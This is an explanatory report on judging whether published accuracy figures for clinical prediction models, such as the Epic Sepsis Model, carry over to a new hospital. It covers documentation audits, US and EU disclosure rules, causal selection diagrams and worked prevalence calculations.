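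The wording of place and time had a smaller effect in an example from Alpers and Westphal. They trained models on records from a 1990s international stroke trial to predict death within 14 days from 21 facts about each patient. Their main analysis used the five countries with the most patients. They tested the models on held-out patients from the same data, patients from the following year, patients from a country absent from the training data, and combinations of these. On average, the models did about as well in the following year as on held-out patients, and up to a few points worse in the other tests.

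Alpers and Westphal estimated that AUROC would fall by 0.012 in a new country, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.051 to a rise of 0.028. But the countries differed considerably. With 5,000 training patients, the expected AUROC was 0.78 for the same population and 0.77 for a new country, but the range of plausible values was about twice as wide for the new country (0.67 to 0.88, compared with 0.73 to 0.83). Ordinary hospitals probably differ more, because every hospital in the trial had followed the same protocol and admission criteria.

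### Facts that a forecast needs

After writing down its forecast, the deployer can search the documentation for relevant facts. The table lists the most useful ones for a clinical model, and most have counterparts in other kinds of systems.

| Fact in the documentation | What a deployer can infer from it |
|---|---|
| Rules for including and excluding patients | Whether the test covered patients like its own, and which difficult cases the testers left out |
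| How the testers defined and identified the outcome | Whether the published sensitivity refers to the cases that its own staff would count |
| How and when staff recorded each input | Whether the model would have the same information at the same moment on its own wards |
| Unit of scoring and time window | Whether the figures describe whole stays or single alerts |
| Threshold, with the share of patients flagged | The likely workload, and whether the published sensitivity applies to the threshold it plans to use |
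| Results by subgroup | How performance might change with a different mix of patients |
| Results by site | How much performance varies from place to place |
| Dates of the data and treatment at the time | Whether medical practice has changed since the test |
| Software version and any local tuning | Whether the figures describe the product it will receive |

Some of these facts are useful to a reader who has only the documents. For example, if a developer reports widely different results at five sites, any new hospital should be cautious about relying on the average. Other facts, such as the age profile of patients, help only when the deployer can compare them with the same facts about its own setting.

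Exclusions can change a headline figure by several percentage points. Tuttle and colleagues left out 119 stays in which the model produced its first score only after sepsis had begun. That is reasonable for measuring how good the scores are once they exist. But the imaginary hospital wants to know what share of all its sepsis cases the model will flag in advance, so it should count those stays as misses. Sensitivity then drops from 62% (650 of 1,049 cases) to 56% (650 of 1,168), barely above the hospital's forecast of 55%.

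The subgroup results make the forecast worse for this hospital. Only about a quarter of the stays at Tufts involved patients over 69. For them, the AUROC was 0.75 and the specificity was 68%, compared with 99% for patients under 34. If all the imaginary hospital's patients were over 69 and the model performed as it did for that age group at Tufts, it would flag nearly 350 stays a month. The overall figures had suggested 160, which is within the 200 that the sepsis team can review. The age breakdown therefore reverses the forecast, even though the hospital has not yet run the model on any patients. The breakdown by sex would have changed little, since the AUROC was 0.86 for both men and women.

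Results by site are especially important because a deployer can't reconstruct them from a pooled figure. An AUROC of 0.80 across five hospitals could mean the model scored about 0.80 at each, or that it did very well at three and badly at two. The two cases justify different levels of confidence about a sixth hospital.

The facts about inputs and treatment are harder to interpret. Alpers and Westphal use the term "interfering events" for things that change a model's prediction or prevent it from making one. Treatment after the prediction is a common example. The stroke trial assigned aspirin and heparin at random. If a hospital used a model from that trial, doctors would choose the treatment based on the patient's condition, and perhaps on the model's score. Patients could then have different outcomes from trial patients with the same recorded facts. The Tufts researchers avoided part of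 this problem by hiding the scores from staff, but it will return in a hospital that shows its nurses the alerts.

Interference can also arise before the prediction, as with the antibiotic orders that raised version 1's scores. To work out how much such an input would matter locally, a hospital would need to know how long before or after sepsis begins its doctors usually order antibiotics.

The software version is the easiest item to check, but it is also easy to overlook. Many people still associate the Epic Sepsis Model with Michigan's AUROC of 0.63, but that result is for version 1, and version 2 is a different type of model.

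### What developers disclose

In 2021, Jonathan Lu, Nigam Shah and other Stanford researchers compared the documentation of 12 Epic models in commercial use with 15 sets of expert guidelines on what developers should report. *Flying in the Dark* (2021), Stanford HAI's summary of the study, reports that the guidelines contained 220 recommendations and that the models met barely 40% of them. But about 90% of the models largely followed the dozen most common recommendations, which concerned the tool's purpose, its training data and the statistical methods for measuring accuracy.

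The 40% is a crude measure because it weights every recommendation equally. The particular gaps are more informative for a forecaster. Only a third of the models had been tested outside the setting where Epic trained them, so for about eight of the 12 a hospital had no result from anywhere else. Much of the documentation had little on the demographic make-up of the training patients, and most of it had nothing on tests for bias by race, ethnicity or sex. Few models came with information on whether their accuracy changed over time. The imaginary hospital would need these facts to adjust an average figure to its own wards.

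Some of these gaps are failures of disclosure and others are failures of testing. If Epic knew the age and sex of its training patients, it could easily have added them to the documents. If nobody had tested a model at a second hospital, a better template would only have made the missing test more obvious. That would still help a buyer, who would know that it was the first to find out whether the model worked elsewhere.

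Models in public repositories usually have documentation, but it often contains little that a forecaster can use. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had fields on safety.

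According to Chae and colleagues, the safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". The developers do not explain how they tested for this, which failures they observed, or what kinds of hostile prompting weakened the safeguards. Because such a warning is true of nearly every language model, a company cannot use it to predict whether one model would cause more trouble than another on its help desk, or how often problems would occur.

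Probably fewer than 75% of the cards are useful on safety. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words from a US government list of AI risks and found terms related to information security in 288 cards, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 256, and to harmful bias in 183. A card can contain these words without reporting the test results a deployer needs.

A company that picks a widely used model because it expects better documentation may not get it. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a model card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using many such terms and the Chinese model family Qwen relatively few.

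Chae and colleagues also point to missing information about where a model's behaviour came from. Many developers train a model partly on text that another model wrote, or use another model to judge its answers during training, but they rarely disclose this in a standard form. So a deployer can't tell whether a model's refusals of harmful requests come from its own developer's safety work or from imitating another system. A deployer that knew of the other system could look up its tests, but would still have to guess how much of its behaviour carried over. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors, the sources of its safety training and the results of practical safety tests.

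The Stanford audit is five years old, and both audits measured whether information was present without testing forecasts that readers made from it. Even so, both found, in very different products, that developers usually explain what a system is for but much less often give results from other settings or describe the conditions in which it fails.

### What deployers can demand by law

A federal rule has supported American hospitals since January 2025, but it is about to lapse. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health record software. The programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to a law firm's briefing, Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*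 (2024).

The HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they offered, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, the attributes covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also needed a process for managing the tools' risks.

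Funding is relevant to a forecast of accuracy because it can show which kind of error the developer has a reason to tolerate. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human reviewers looked at the rest. This doesn't prove that the payment scheme caused the extra denials, but it would be a good reason for a buyer to ask about wrongful denials separately from overall accuracy.

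A newer rule, HTI-5, removes the source attributes and the risk management requirement. ONC published it on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, apart from a few provisions that follow on 1 January, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a report to Congress by the government's audit office. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that developers will also no longer have to keep the attributes up to date. The old requirement stands until 28 December, so a hospital has good reason to save a copy of the attributes for any tool it already uses.

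Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, adds that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. HTI-5 also abolishes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so little can be inferred from that estimate about the cost of the attributes themselves.

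A large majority of public comments on the subject opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that bedside clinicians were never the main readers, and that the attributes mattered to the people who buy software, oversee it and investigate safety problems. This is a strong objection to ONC's first reason. The forecasts described here come from a purchasing or governance committee, months before a nurse sees an alert, so how often nurses open the model card is poor evidence of its usefulness to that committee.

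The argument that other regulators will take over is also doubtful for many products. Nonalgorithmic points out that much of the decision-support software inside health records falls outside the FDA's device review. Only the rule against discrimination remains for those tools, and a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone could comply with that rule and still be a bad purchase.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A small hospital that already depends on one company for its whole record system has much less bargaining power and is less likely to employ statisticians who could make up for missing documents by running their own tests.

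The European Union's AI Act formally requires more. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take into account the geographical and practical setting where they intend the system to work. Article 13 requires them to supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control suit the system's purpose.

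Article 13 is the most useful of the three to a forecaster because it covers several rows of the table of needed facts. Article 10 governs how developers choose their data, but it doesn't give deployers a right to inspect the data. Deployers can't rely on these articles yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

A company that downloads an open-weight language model has less to rely on. Chae and colleagues note that the safety disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act and a similar California law apply mainly to the largest models. Both laws identify these models by the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. For a smaller model, the company usually has only what the developer chose to put on the model card.

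## Deciding which documented figures can be carried to a new setting

After matching the documents to its forecast, a deployer still has to decide which published figures will hold in its own setting. Comparing the two hospitals' statistics is not enough, because one statistical difference can have several causes, each of which calls for a different correction. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a formal method for making this decision. In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011), they observed that research on generalising from studies consisted mostly of "threats", stories about what can go wrong. They wanted to state the conditions under which a result can be carried over and to derive the calculation for doing so.

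In one of their examples, someone wants to apply the result of a Los Angeles treatment trial to New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond equally well in both cities, one can estimate the effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. Suppose instead that the researchers had recorded language skills rather than age. These skills rise with age but don't influence how well the treatment works, and they differ between the two cities. The trial result needs correcting if New Yorkers are older, but not if they are the same age and learn languages earlier. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so the choice depends on knowing why the cities differ.

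### Drawing the differences between two settings

A causal graph shows variables with arrows from causes to their direct effects. Each variable's mechanism is the process that sets its value from its direct causes and unrecorded background factors. To compare a source setting with a target setting, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, turn the graph into a selection diagram by adding selection nodes, drawn as squares labelled S. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the two settings. Where there is no such arrow, the analyst assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. An analyst who draws an S arrow to every variable assumes that the settings have nothing in common, and so can carry no figures from the source to the target.

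*Variable selection for transportability* (2019) describes a practical method of drawing the graph for the source population first, then adding selection nodes wherever the target might differ.

The analyst then checks whether the differences marked by S can affect the outcome in a way that the model's inputs do not account for. This check, called d-separation, involves tracing every path between S and the outcome, whichever way the arrows point, to see whether the known variables block it.

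Most variables on a path block it once their values are known. For example, if age affects the risk of stroke only through blood pressure, a doctor who knows a patient's blood pressure learns nothing more about that risk from the patient's age. The same applies to a common cause of two variables. But a variable where two arrows meet blocks the path until its value, or the value of something it affects, is known. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin tosses. Someone who learns that at least one coin came up tails, and then sees that the first is heads, knows that the second is tails.

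If the inputs block every path between S and the outcome, patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both settings.

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives a medical example in which the check fails. A model predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves the pain, and both effects are the same at every hospital. The records do not include smoking, which raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin because of the risk of heart disease. Hospitals differ in their prescribing habits, so S points to aspirin.

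The path from S to cancer runs through aspirin and then smoking. Arrows from S and smoking meet at aspirin, so a model that uses aspirin as an input opens the path. Aspirin is a sign of smoking at a hospital that gives it mainly to smokers, and a much weaker sign at one that gives it to everybody over 60. Leaving aspirin out and using only chest pain does not help, because aspirin affects chest pain. Recording smoking and adding it to the model would block the path again. A deployer who sees "aspirin" in a list of inputs could therefore ask how the developer's hospital prescribed it, even though the disease is the same in both places.

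### Different patients with the same risks

The simplest useful case is one where the hospitals differ only in which patients they see. Write P for probabilities in the source and P* for probabilities in the target, x for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome. The diagram is S → X → Y. The inputs block the only path from S to the outcome, so

P*(y | x) = P(y | x)

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average loss is the error rate. A fixed model makes the same prediction for the same inputs anywhere, and here the risk at those inputs is also the same, so the average loss at each x carries over. Only the mix of patients changes:

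target loss = sum over all x of P*(x) × (source loss at x)

Suppose 30% of patients with diabetes and 5% of other patients get a wound infection after a certain operation, and a model flags everyone with diabetes. The model is wrong about 70% of the patients it flags and 5% of those it does not. At the developer's hospital, half the patients have diabetes, so the error rate there is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 70% = 37.5%. At the deployer's hospital, only a fifth of the patients have diabetes, so the error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18%.

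The PPV is 30% at both hospitals. Sensitivity drops from 86% to 60% because more of the infections at the new hospital occur in patients without diabetes, while specificity rises from 58% to 84%. These two changes nearly cancel out in the AUROC, which is 0.72 at both hospitals. A deployer who checked only the AUROC would conclude that nothing had changed, although the model misses 40% of infections at the new hospital instead of 14%.

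The deployer can find P*(x), one of the two quantities the formula needs, by counting its own patients, without running the model. The developer can work out the other, the loss at each x, from its test records. Developers seldom publish it, because the table would need a row for every combination of inputs. Ten yes-or-no inputs make 1,024 combinations, and a sepsis model has many more inputs than that. Developers usually publish results for a few subgroups instead, such as age bands.

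Using subgroup results requires a stronger assumption. The earlier estimate that a rural hospital would have nearly 350 flagged stays a month came from the Tufts results for patients over 69. It assumes that patients over 69 at the two hospitals are alike in everything else that affects their scores and their risk of sepsis. If the rural hospital sends its sickest patients elsewhere, the estimate is probably too high, even if patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both hospitals.

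*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) gives two conditions for estimating a model's loss in a target population without any outcomes from that population. Patients with the same inputs must have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, and every kind of patient in the target must also be able to occur in the source. The method gives more weight to source patients who resemble the target population, so it needs the developer's individual records and a sample of inputs from the deployer.

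Documents are much better at revealing a breach of the second condition. If a developer excluded children, or patient stays with long gaps in the early scores, its list of exclusions shows that the published figures don't cover them. There is no similar list of ways the same inputs might indicate a different risk in another setting.

The method works even if the model predicts poorly. Steingrimsson and colleagues assume only that both populations have the same true relationship between inputs and outcome. But having the same average outcome for each set of inputs is not enough. Suppose a model predicts length of stay, and patients of a certain kind stay five days on average at two hospitals. If nearly all of them stay four to six days at one hospital, while at the other some leave after a day and others stay three weeks, the same prediction will have much larger errors at the second. This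 problem does not arise for yes-or-no outcomes, because their average determines the whole distribution.

They also introduce the term "prediction error modifier" for any characteristic associated with larger or smaller errors. Deployers most need to compare the distribution of these characteristics between the documented population and their own. If a model is equally accurate for men and women, a hospital with more women has no reason to adjust the published error rate for that difference alone.

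*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same two conditions are enough to estimate sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUROC in the target setting. Sensitivity, for example, is the sum of the true risks of the target patients the model would flag, divided by the sum for all target patients. The true risk at each x comes from source data on outcomes, so the model's own scores are a safe substitute only if they are well calibrated. With several source studies, each kind of target patient has to occur in at least one of them. A developer can therefore support forecasts for a wider range of customers by testing in both a children's hospital and a general hospital than by testing in only one.

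### The same disease at a different prevalence

In diagnosis, the arrow between inputs and outcome usually runs the other way, because the disease causes the findings. If two hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, the diagram is S → Y → X. The disease looks the same wherever it occurs, so P*(x | y) = P(x | y). Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend only on how the model's scores are distributed among people with the disease and among people without it, so all three carry over unchanged. The risk at given inputs does not, but Bayes' rule corrects it:

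P*(y | x) = P(x | y) × P*(y) ÷ (sum of the same product over all outcomes)

If only prevalence differs between settings, the deployer has to supply only its own prevalence. Warner and colleagues made this assumption in 1961, and the earlier calculation that applied the Epic Sepsis Model's Colorado results to Michigan relied on it too. That calculation gave too high a PPV, so the two tests must have differed in more than prevalence.

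Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, turned these two cases into a rule for readers of validation studies. He defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, with no change in how the effects follow from them. In prognosis, the causes are patient characteristics such as age and cholesterol, and the effect is a future event, so a shift should change discrimination (how well the model separates people with and without the outcome) but not calibration. In diagnosis, the cause is the disease, so a shift should change calibration but not discrimination.

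One of his examples is a model that uses age and diabetes to predict cardiovascular events over ten years. If a diabetes clinic adopts the model after it was tested in general practice, every patient has diabetes, so that input no longer helps to tell them apart. The AUROC falls, but the predicted risks can still be right. For diagnosis, he simulated a test whose result averages one standard deviation higher in people with the disease. Its AUROC is about 0.76 whether 20% or 50% of patients have the disease, but a model calibrated at 20% prevalence underestimates risk at 50%.

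The guarantee for prognosis holds only if the model was perfectly calibrated for every kind of patient in the source. If the model overestimates risk in people over 80, its average calibration will get worse in a hospital with more of them.

Van Amsterdam tested part of the rule on a public registry of cardiovascular models. For 1,170 external validations of 342 models, he compared the AUROC with the one in the original study. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the rule, but only 16 of the validations involved diagnostic models, and the registry had no usable figures on calibration. Other reviews have found that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models do vary with prevalence. Van Amsterdam suggests that this is partly because many diagnostic models also use causes of the disease, such as age.

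Sepsis models use both causes and effects of sepsis as inputs. Age and existing illness raise the risk of sepsis, while fever and low blood pressure can result from it. With this mix of inputs, neither AUROC nor calibration is guaranteed to stay the same in a new setting, so a deployer should expect both to change.

The rule also affects how a deployer should interpret a developer's report of the same AUROC and calibration at two sites. Van Amsterdam argues that such results mainly show that the sites were alike, rather than that the system transfers, and that it is more reassuring when one measure holds steady while the other changes as expected. He goes slightly too far in calling this proof, since he also notes that opposite changes can cancel out and leave the AUROC unchanged, as in the wound infection example.

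### When no source data are enough

The hardest case is when the outcome rate among patients with the same inputs differs between settings (X → Y ← S). Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that no choice of inputs makes the model stable in this case, because nothing can block a direct arrow from S to the outcome. Van Amsterdam excludes it from his definition of case mix because it allows no conclusion about either calibration or discrimination.

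Suppose a second hospital is considering the wound infection model. Half of its patients have diabetes, as at the developer's hospital, but 28% of its patients get an infection, compared with 17.5% at the developer's. Perhaps its operating theatres are less clean, which doubles the odds of infection for every patient. Or it may manage blood sugar badly after surgery, which harms only patients with diabetes. Or it may have less clean theatres but give protective antibiotics to patients with diabetes, so that only patients without diabetes get more infections.

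| | Risk without diabetes | Risk with diabetes | All patients | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's hospital | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 86% | 30% |
| Second hospital, odds doubled for everybody | 10% | 46% | 28% | 83% | 46% |
| Second hospital, only patients with diabetes do worse | 5% | 51% | 28% | 91% | 51% |
| Second hospital, only patients without diabetes do worse | 26% | 30% | 28% | 54% | 30% |

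The last three rows match on everything in the developer's documents and on the second hospital's patient mix and overall infection rate, but the model would catch 54% of infections in one row and 91% in another.

Pearl and Bareinboim use this kind of argument to define transportability. A figure is transportable if it is the same in any two possible worlds that fit the diagram and match all the available data. To prove that a figure is not transportable, one only has to describe two such worlds in which it differs. More source data would not help, because testing another million patients would make the developer's own 5% and 30% more precise but leave the last three rows as far apart as before. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that decides, for any selection diagram, whether a treatment effect is transportable.

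If the model had a single input, the second hospital could look up its infection rates for patients with and without diabetes. For a model with 50 inputs, the equivalent is local validation, which means following the hospital's own patients and comparing their outcomes with the model's scores.

A further assumption can sometimes supply the missing information. The 2024 paper by Steingrimsson and colleagues considers the case where every patient's odds of the outcome differ from those in the source by the same factor. The deployer can then calculate that factor from the overall outcome rate in their setting. In the table, the row that fits this assumption is the one with doubled odds and a sensitivity of 83%. But without outcomes from the target, nobody can check that the factor is the same for every patient.

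In 2011 Pearl and Bareinboim also proposed classifying prediction problems by what one has to measure again in the target setting. The list below classifies the cases so far, and one new case, in this way.

| How the settings differ | Diagram | What carries over | What the deployer must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In nothing that affects the inputs or outcome | No S | Every published figure | Nothing |
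| In which patients they see | S → X → Y | Risk at given inputs | Its own mix of inputs |
| In how common the disease is | S → Y → X | Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC | Its own prevalence |
| In how the findings arise, or how staff record them | Y → X ← S | Prevalence | Findings in its own patients with and without the disease |
| In the risk at given inputs | X → Y ← S | The mix of inputs | Outcomes of its own patients |

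A deployer that has just the developer's papers can use only the first row. Summary facts about its own setting are enough for the second and third rows if the papers report the figures that the calculation needs from the source setting. The last two rows usually require outcome data.

### A test order as an input

The fourth row is easy to overlook because the disease and the patients can be the same in both places. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test for 80 of these 100 and for 90 of the other 900. A model that flags every patient with an order and no one else raises 170 flags, of which 80 are correct, so its PPV is 47%. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Its AUROC is 0.85, with ties counted as half.

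A second hospital has the same prevalence, ages and illnesses, but it tests everyone on arrival, so the model flags all 1,000 patients. Its PPV is 10%, equal to the prevalence, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every patient gets the same output and can't be ranked.

The diagram is Y → order ← S, since both sepsis and local habit affect whether a doctor orders the test. A deployer who corrected only for prevalence would have predicted a PPV of 47%, because the prevalence is identical. Comparing age, sex and existing illness would not have revealed the problem either. Even a good external validation would have been misleading if doctors at the validation hospital ordered tests as selectively as those at the developer's hospital.

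The deployer would have had warning if it had known that the model uses the test order itself as well as the result, and that 17% of patients at the developer's hospital had the test. A developer could state both facts in one line of a table of inputs, and the deployer already knows that it tests 100% of its own patients.

The second fact predicts the failure so well only because testing everyone is an extreme policy. Suppose a third hospital tests 400 of its 1,000 patients. If these include all 100 patients with sepsis, the AUROC is 0.83 and the PPV is 25%. If doctors instead test 40% of patients with sepsis and 40% of those without it, the AUROC is 0.5 and the PPV is 10%. The overall share of patients tested is the same in both cases, so to predict these figures the hospital would need to know how often its doctors test patients who turn out to have sepsis.

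Real models usually combine the test order with the result and other inputs, which makes the effect of a change in testing less drastic and harder to predict. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) simulates doctors who order a test for 73% of patients with a disease and 27% of those without, and a model that uses both the order and the result. A small increase in testing improved the model slightly because it had more results to use. A large increase made it worse, and a decrease did more harm than an equal increase. A deployer therefore can't assume that more testing than at the source always helps or always hurts.

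A developer could look for such weaknesses before selling the model. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) proposes a way for an outside reviewer, such as the FDA, to find which ordering habits would make a diagnostic model perform badly. The method searches the existing test data for the subset of patients that represents the worst such change. The example uses two sepsis models and 10,000 patients. If a developer published the result, a hospital could check whether its own habits resemble those under which the model performs badly.

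Lasko and colleagues draw a causal graph of health records in which the hospital influences what staff record, when and how. A model could block that influence by using the true causes and effects of a disease, but it has only the recorded observations, which don't block it. A powerful model can identify which hospital a record came from and use that in its predictions. The AUROC in the developer's documents would then partly measure how well the model identifies the developer's hospitals.

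### Calculating the worst case

If a figure is not transportable, it may still be possible to put an upper bound on the error rate in the new setting. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a general method for finding the highest error rate among all the worlds that fit the source data and the selection diagram.

The method lists every way each variable could respond to its causes. For example, a yes-or-no outcome with one yes-or-no input has four possible responses: always yes, always no, the same as the input, or the opposite. A possible world is a set of proportions in which these responses occur. A computer searches for the proportions that make the model's error as large as possible while reproducing the source data and keeping every mechanism without an S arrow the same across settings. When there are too many variables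 to list every response, the method uses neural networks instead, and the result is exact only with unlimited data.

One of their simulations shows that good results from two sites can be misleading. It compares three models that predict the same outcome. The first uses the outcome's causes and another reading that is very informative at both sites but whose mechanism may change. The second uses only the causes, and the third uses only a stable effect of the outcome.

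| Inputs | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in one target | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and an unstable reading | 1% | 4% | 49% | 90% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | About 20% |
| A stable effect | 3% | 5% | 4% | About 5% |

A buyer with only the error rates from the two sources would choose the first model, which is no better than a coin toss in the target. The table also counts against the common advice to prefer models that use causes, since the model that uses only a stable effect does much better. Transfer depends on whether the link between a model's inputs and the outcome can change between settings. A buyer cannot tell this from the source error rates and has to know how the data arise.

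The method gave similar results with images of handwritten digits whose colour usually matched their label in the source data. If the link between colour and label changed, a classifier trained in the ordinary way could be wrong up to 95% of the time, while one trained on grey images would be wrong at most 25% of the time. Jalaldoust and colleagues' method reached the same 25%, but they caution against comparing it directly with ordinary training because their method had the diagram to work from.

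A worst case can be too pessimistic to help with a decision. In the wound infection example, if the hospital knows only its patient mix and overall infection rate, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because all the infections could occur in one group. If the hospital assumes that neither group has a lower risk than at the developer's hospital, the range narrows to between 54% and 91% (the last two rows of the earlier table). That may be enough to reject the model if the hospital needs 95% sensitivity, but not enough to accept it if the hospital needs 80%.

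Deployers usually cannot calculate such limits from documents, because the method requires the full source data. A developer could run it for a few likely differences, such as changes in test ordering, and publish the results next to the average error rate.

### Defending a missing arrow

The main objection to selection diagrams is that their conclusions depend on which arrows the analyst leaves out. Documents can make an omission plausible but cannot prove it right. Warner and colleagues, in effect, wrongly left out the arrow from S to the findings. Data from the two settings may not expose such a mistake either. Pearl and Bareinboim warn that two populations can have identical statistics and still differ profoundly in their mechanisms.

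Results from several sites help somewhat, because if patients with the same inputs had the same risk at five hospitals, they are more likely to have that risk at a sixth. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2024) describe a formal check that compares different source studies' forecasts for the same target. If the forecasts disagree, at least one assumption is false, though the check does not show which. Even if the forecasts agree, the target may still differ from all the sources.

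Drawing the diagram is also hard. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that it takes more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, because the analyst has to know how two places differ as well as how each one works. Often nobody knows both the developer's hospitals and the deployer's wards. Ploddi and colleagues found only 18 papers on methods for building clinical models that transfer better. They report that researchers rarely use these methods, including selection diagrams, perhaps because few have heard of them.

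A hospital that does not draw a diagram still makes assumptions. If it uses the published AUROC unchanged, it assumes that none of the differences between the two settings affects that figure, which is the strongest assumption in the list (first row). Pearl and Bareinboim argue that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because an explicit assumption attracts criticism. That criticism is useful to a purchasing committee. If the committee writes down that its doctors order lactate tests for the same kinds of patients as the developer's doctors do, an emergency nurse can quickly point out that the hospital tests everyone. If nobody knows whether an assumption is true, the committee can draw the arrow and accept that fewer of the published figures carry over.

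## Calculating expected performance in the new setting

Once a deployer has decided which published figures to carry over, it can use them to forecast the model's performance on its own patients. The simplest calculation needs only one local number, the prevalence. More ambitious calculations need either the model's scores on local patients or the developer's patient records, though a deployer almost never has the developer's records.

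### Adjusting for prevalence

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, Bayes' rule gives the PPV in the new one:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Sensitivity times prevalence is the share of all patients who both have the outcome and set off an alert. (1 − specificity) times (1 − prevalence) is the share who set off an alert without having the outcome.

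The results for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems test this formula. Suppose MetroHealth in Cleveland had known only its own sepsis prevalence of 1.8% and Michigan's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 83%. In 1,000 encounters, it would have expected correct alerts for 11 of 18 sepsis cases and false alarms for 167 of the other 982 encounters. That is 178 flagged encounters, with a PPV of about 6%. Wong, Currey and colleagues observed a PPV of 20% at MetroHealth, which had about 54 flagged encounters per 1,000.

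Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, so the formula lowered the forecast positive predictive value (PPV), but the real PPV was higher. Michigan's own PPV of 13%, without adjustment, would have been a better forecast.

The mistake was to assume that specificity would stay at 83%. At MetroHealth it was 96%, and with that figure Bayes' rule gives a PPV of 22%, which agrees with the observed 20%, allowing for rounding.

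One likely reason for the change is the length of the encounters. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted an encounter as flagged if any of its scores crossed the threshold, and the median patient had 93 scores at Michigan but only 11 at MetroHealth. If every score had an independent 0.2% chance of causing a false alarm, 17% of patients with 93 scores would have at least one, compared with 2% of patients with 11. Successive scores for the same patient are closely related, so the real effect must be smaller, but a longer stay still raises the chance of a flag.

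A medical test's accuracy depends on who takes it, which researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. A reader who applied this rule to Michigan's 83% specificity would have forecast at most 84% for MetroHealth, so the average pattern across many tests is a poor guide to any one of them. The article also describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in patients with lower blood pressure and by only 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure. The sepsis alerts differed about as much between hospitals, multiplying the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth and 3.5 at Michigan.

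The same calculation works for every pair of health systems. Each row below uses one system's specificity to forecast the PPV at the others.

| Source of the specificity | PPV at Michigan | PPV at Oregon | PPV at Emory | PPV at MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | – | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| Oregon | 18% | – | 15% | 8% |
| Emory | 30% | 41% | – | 15% |
| MetroHealth | 39% | 51% | 35% | – |
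| Observed | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

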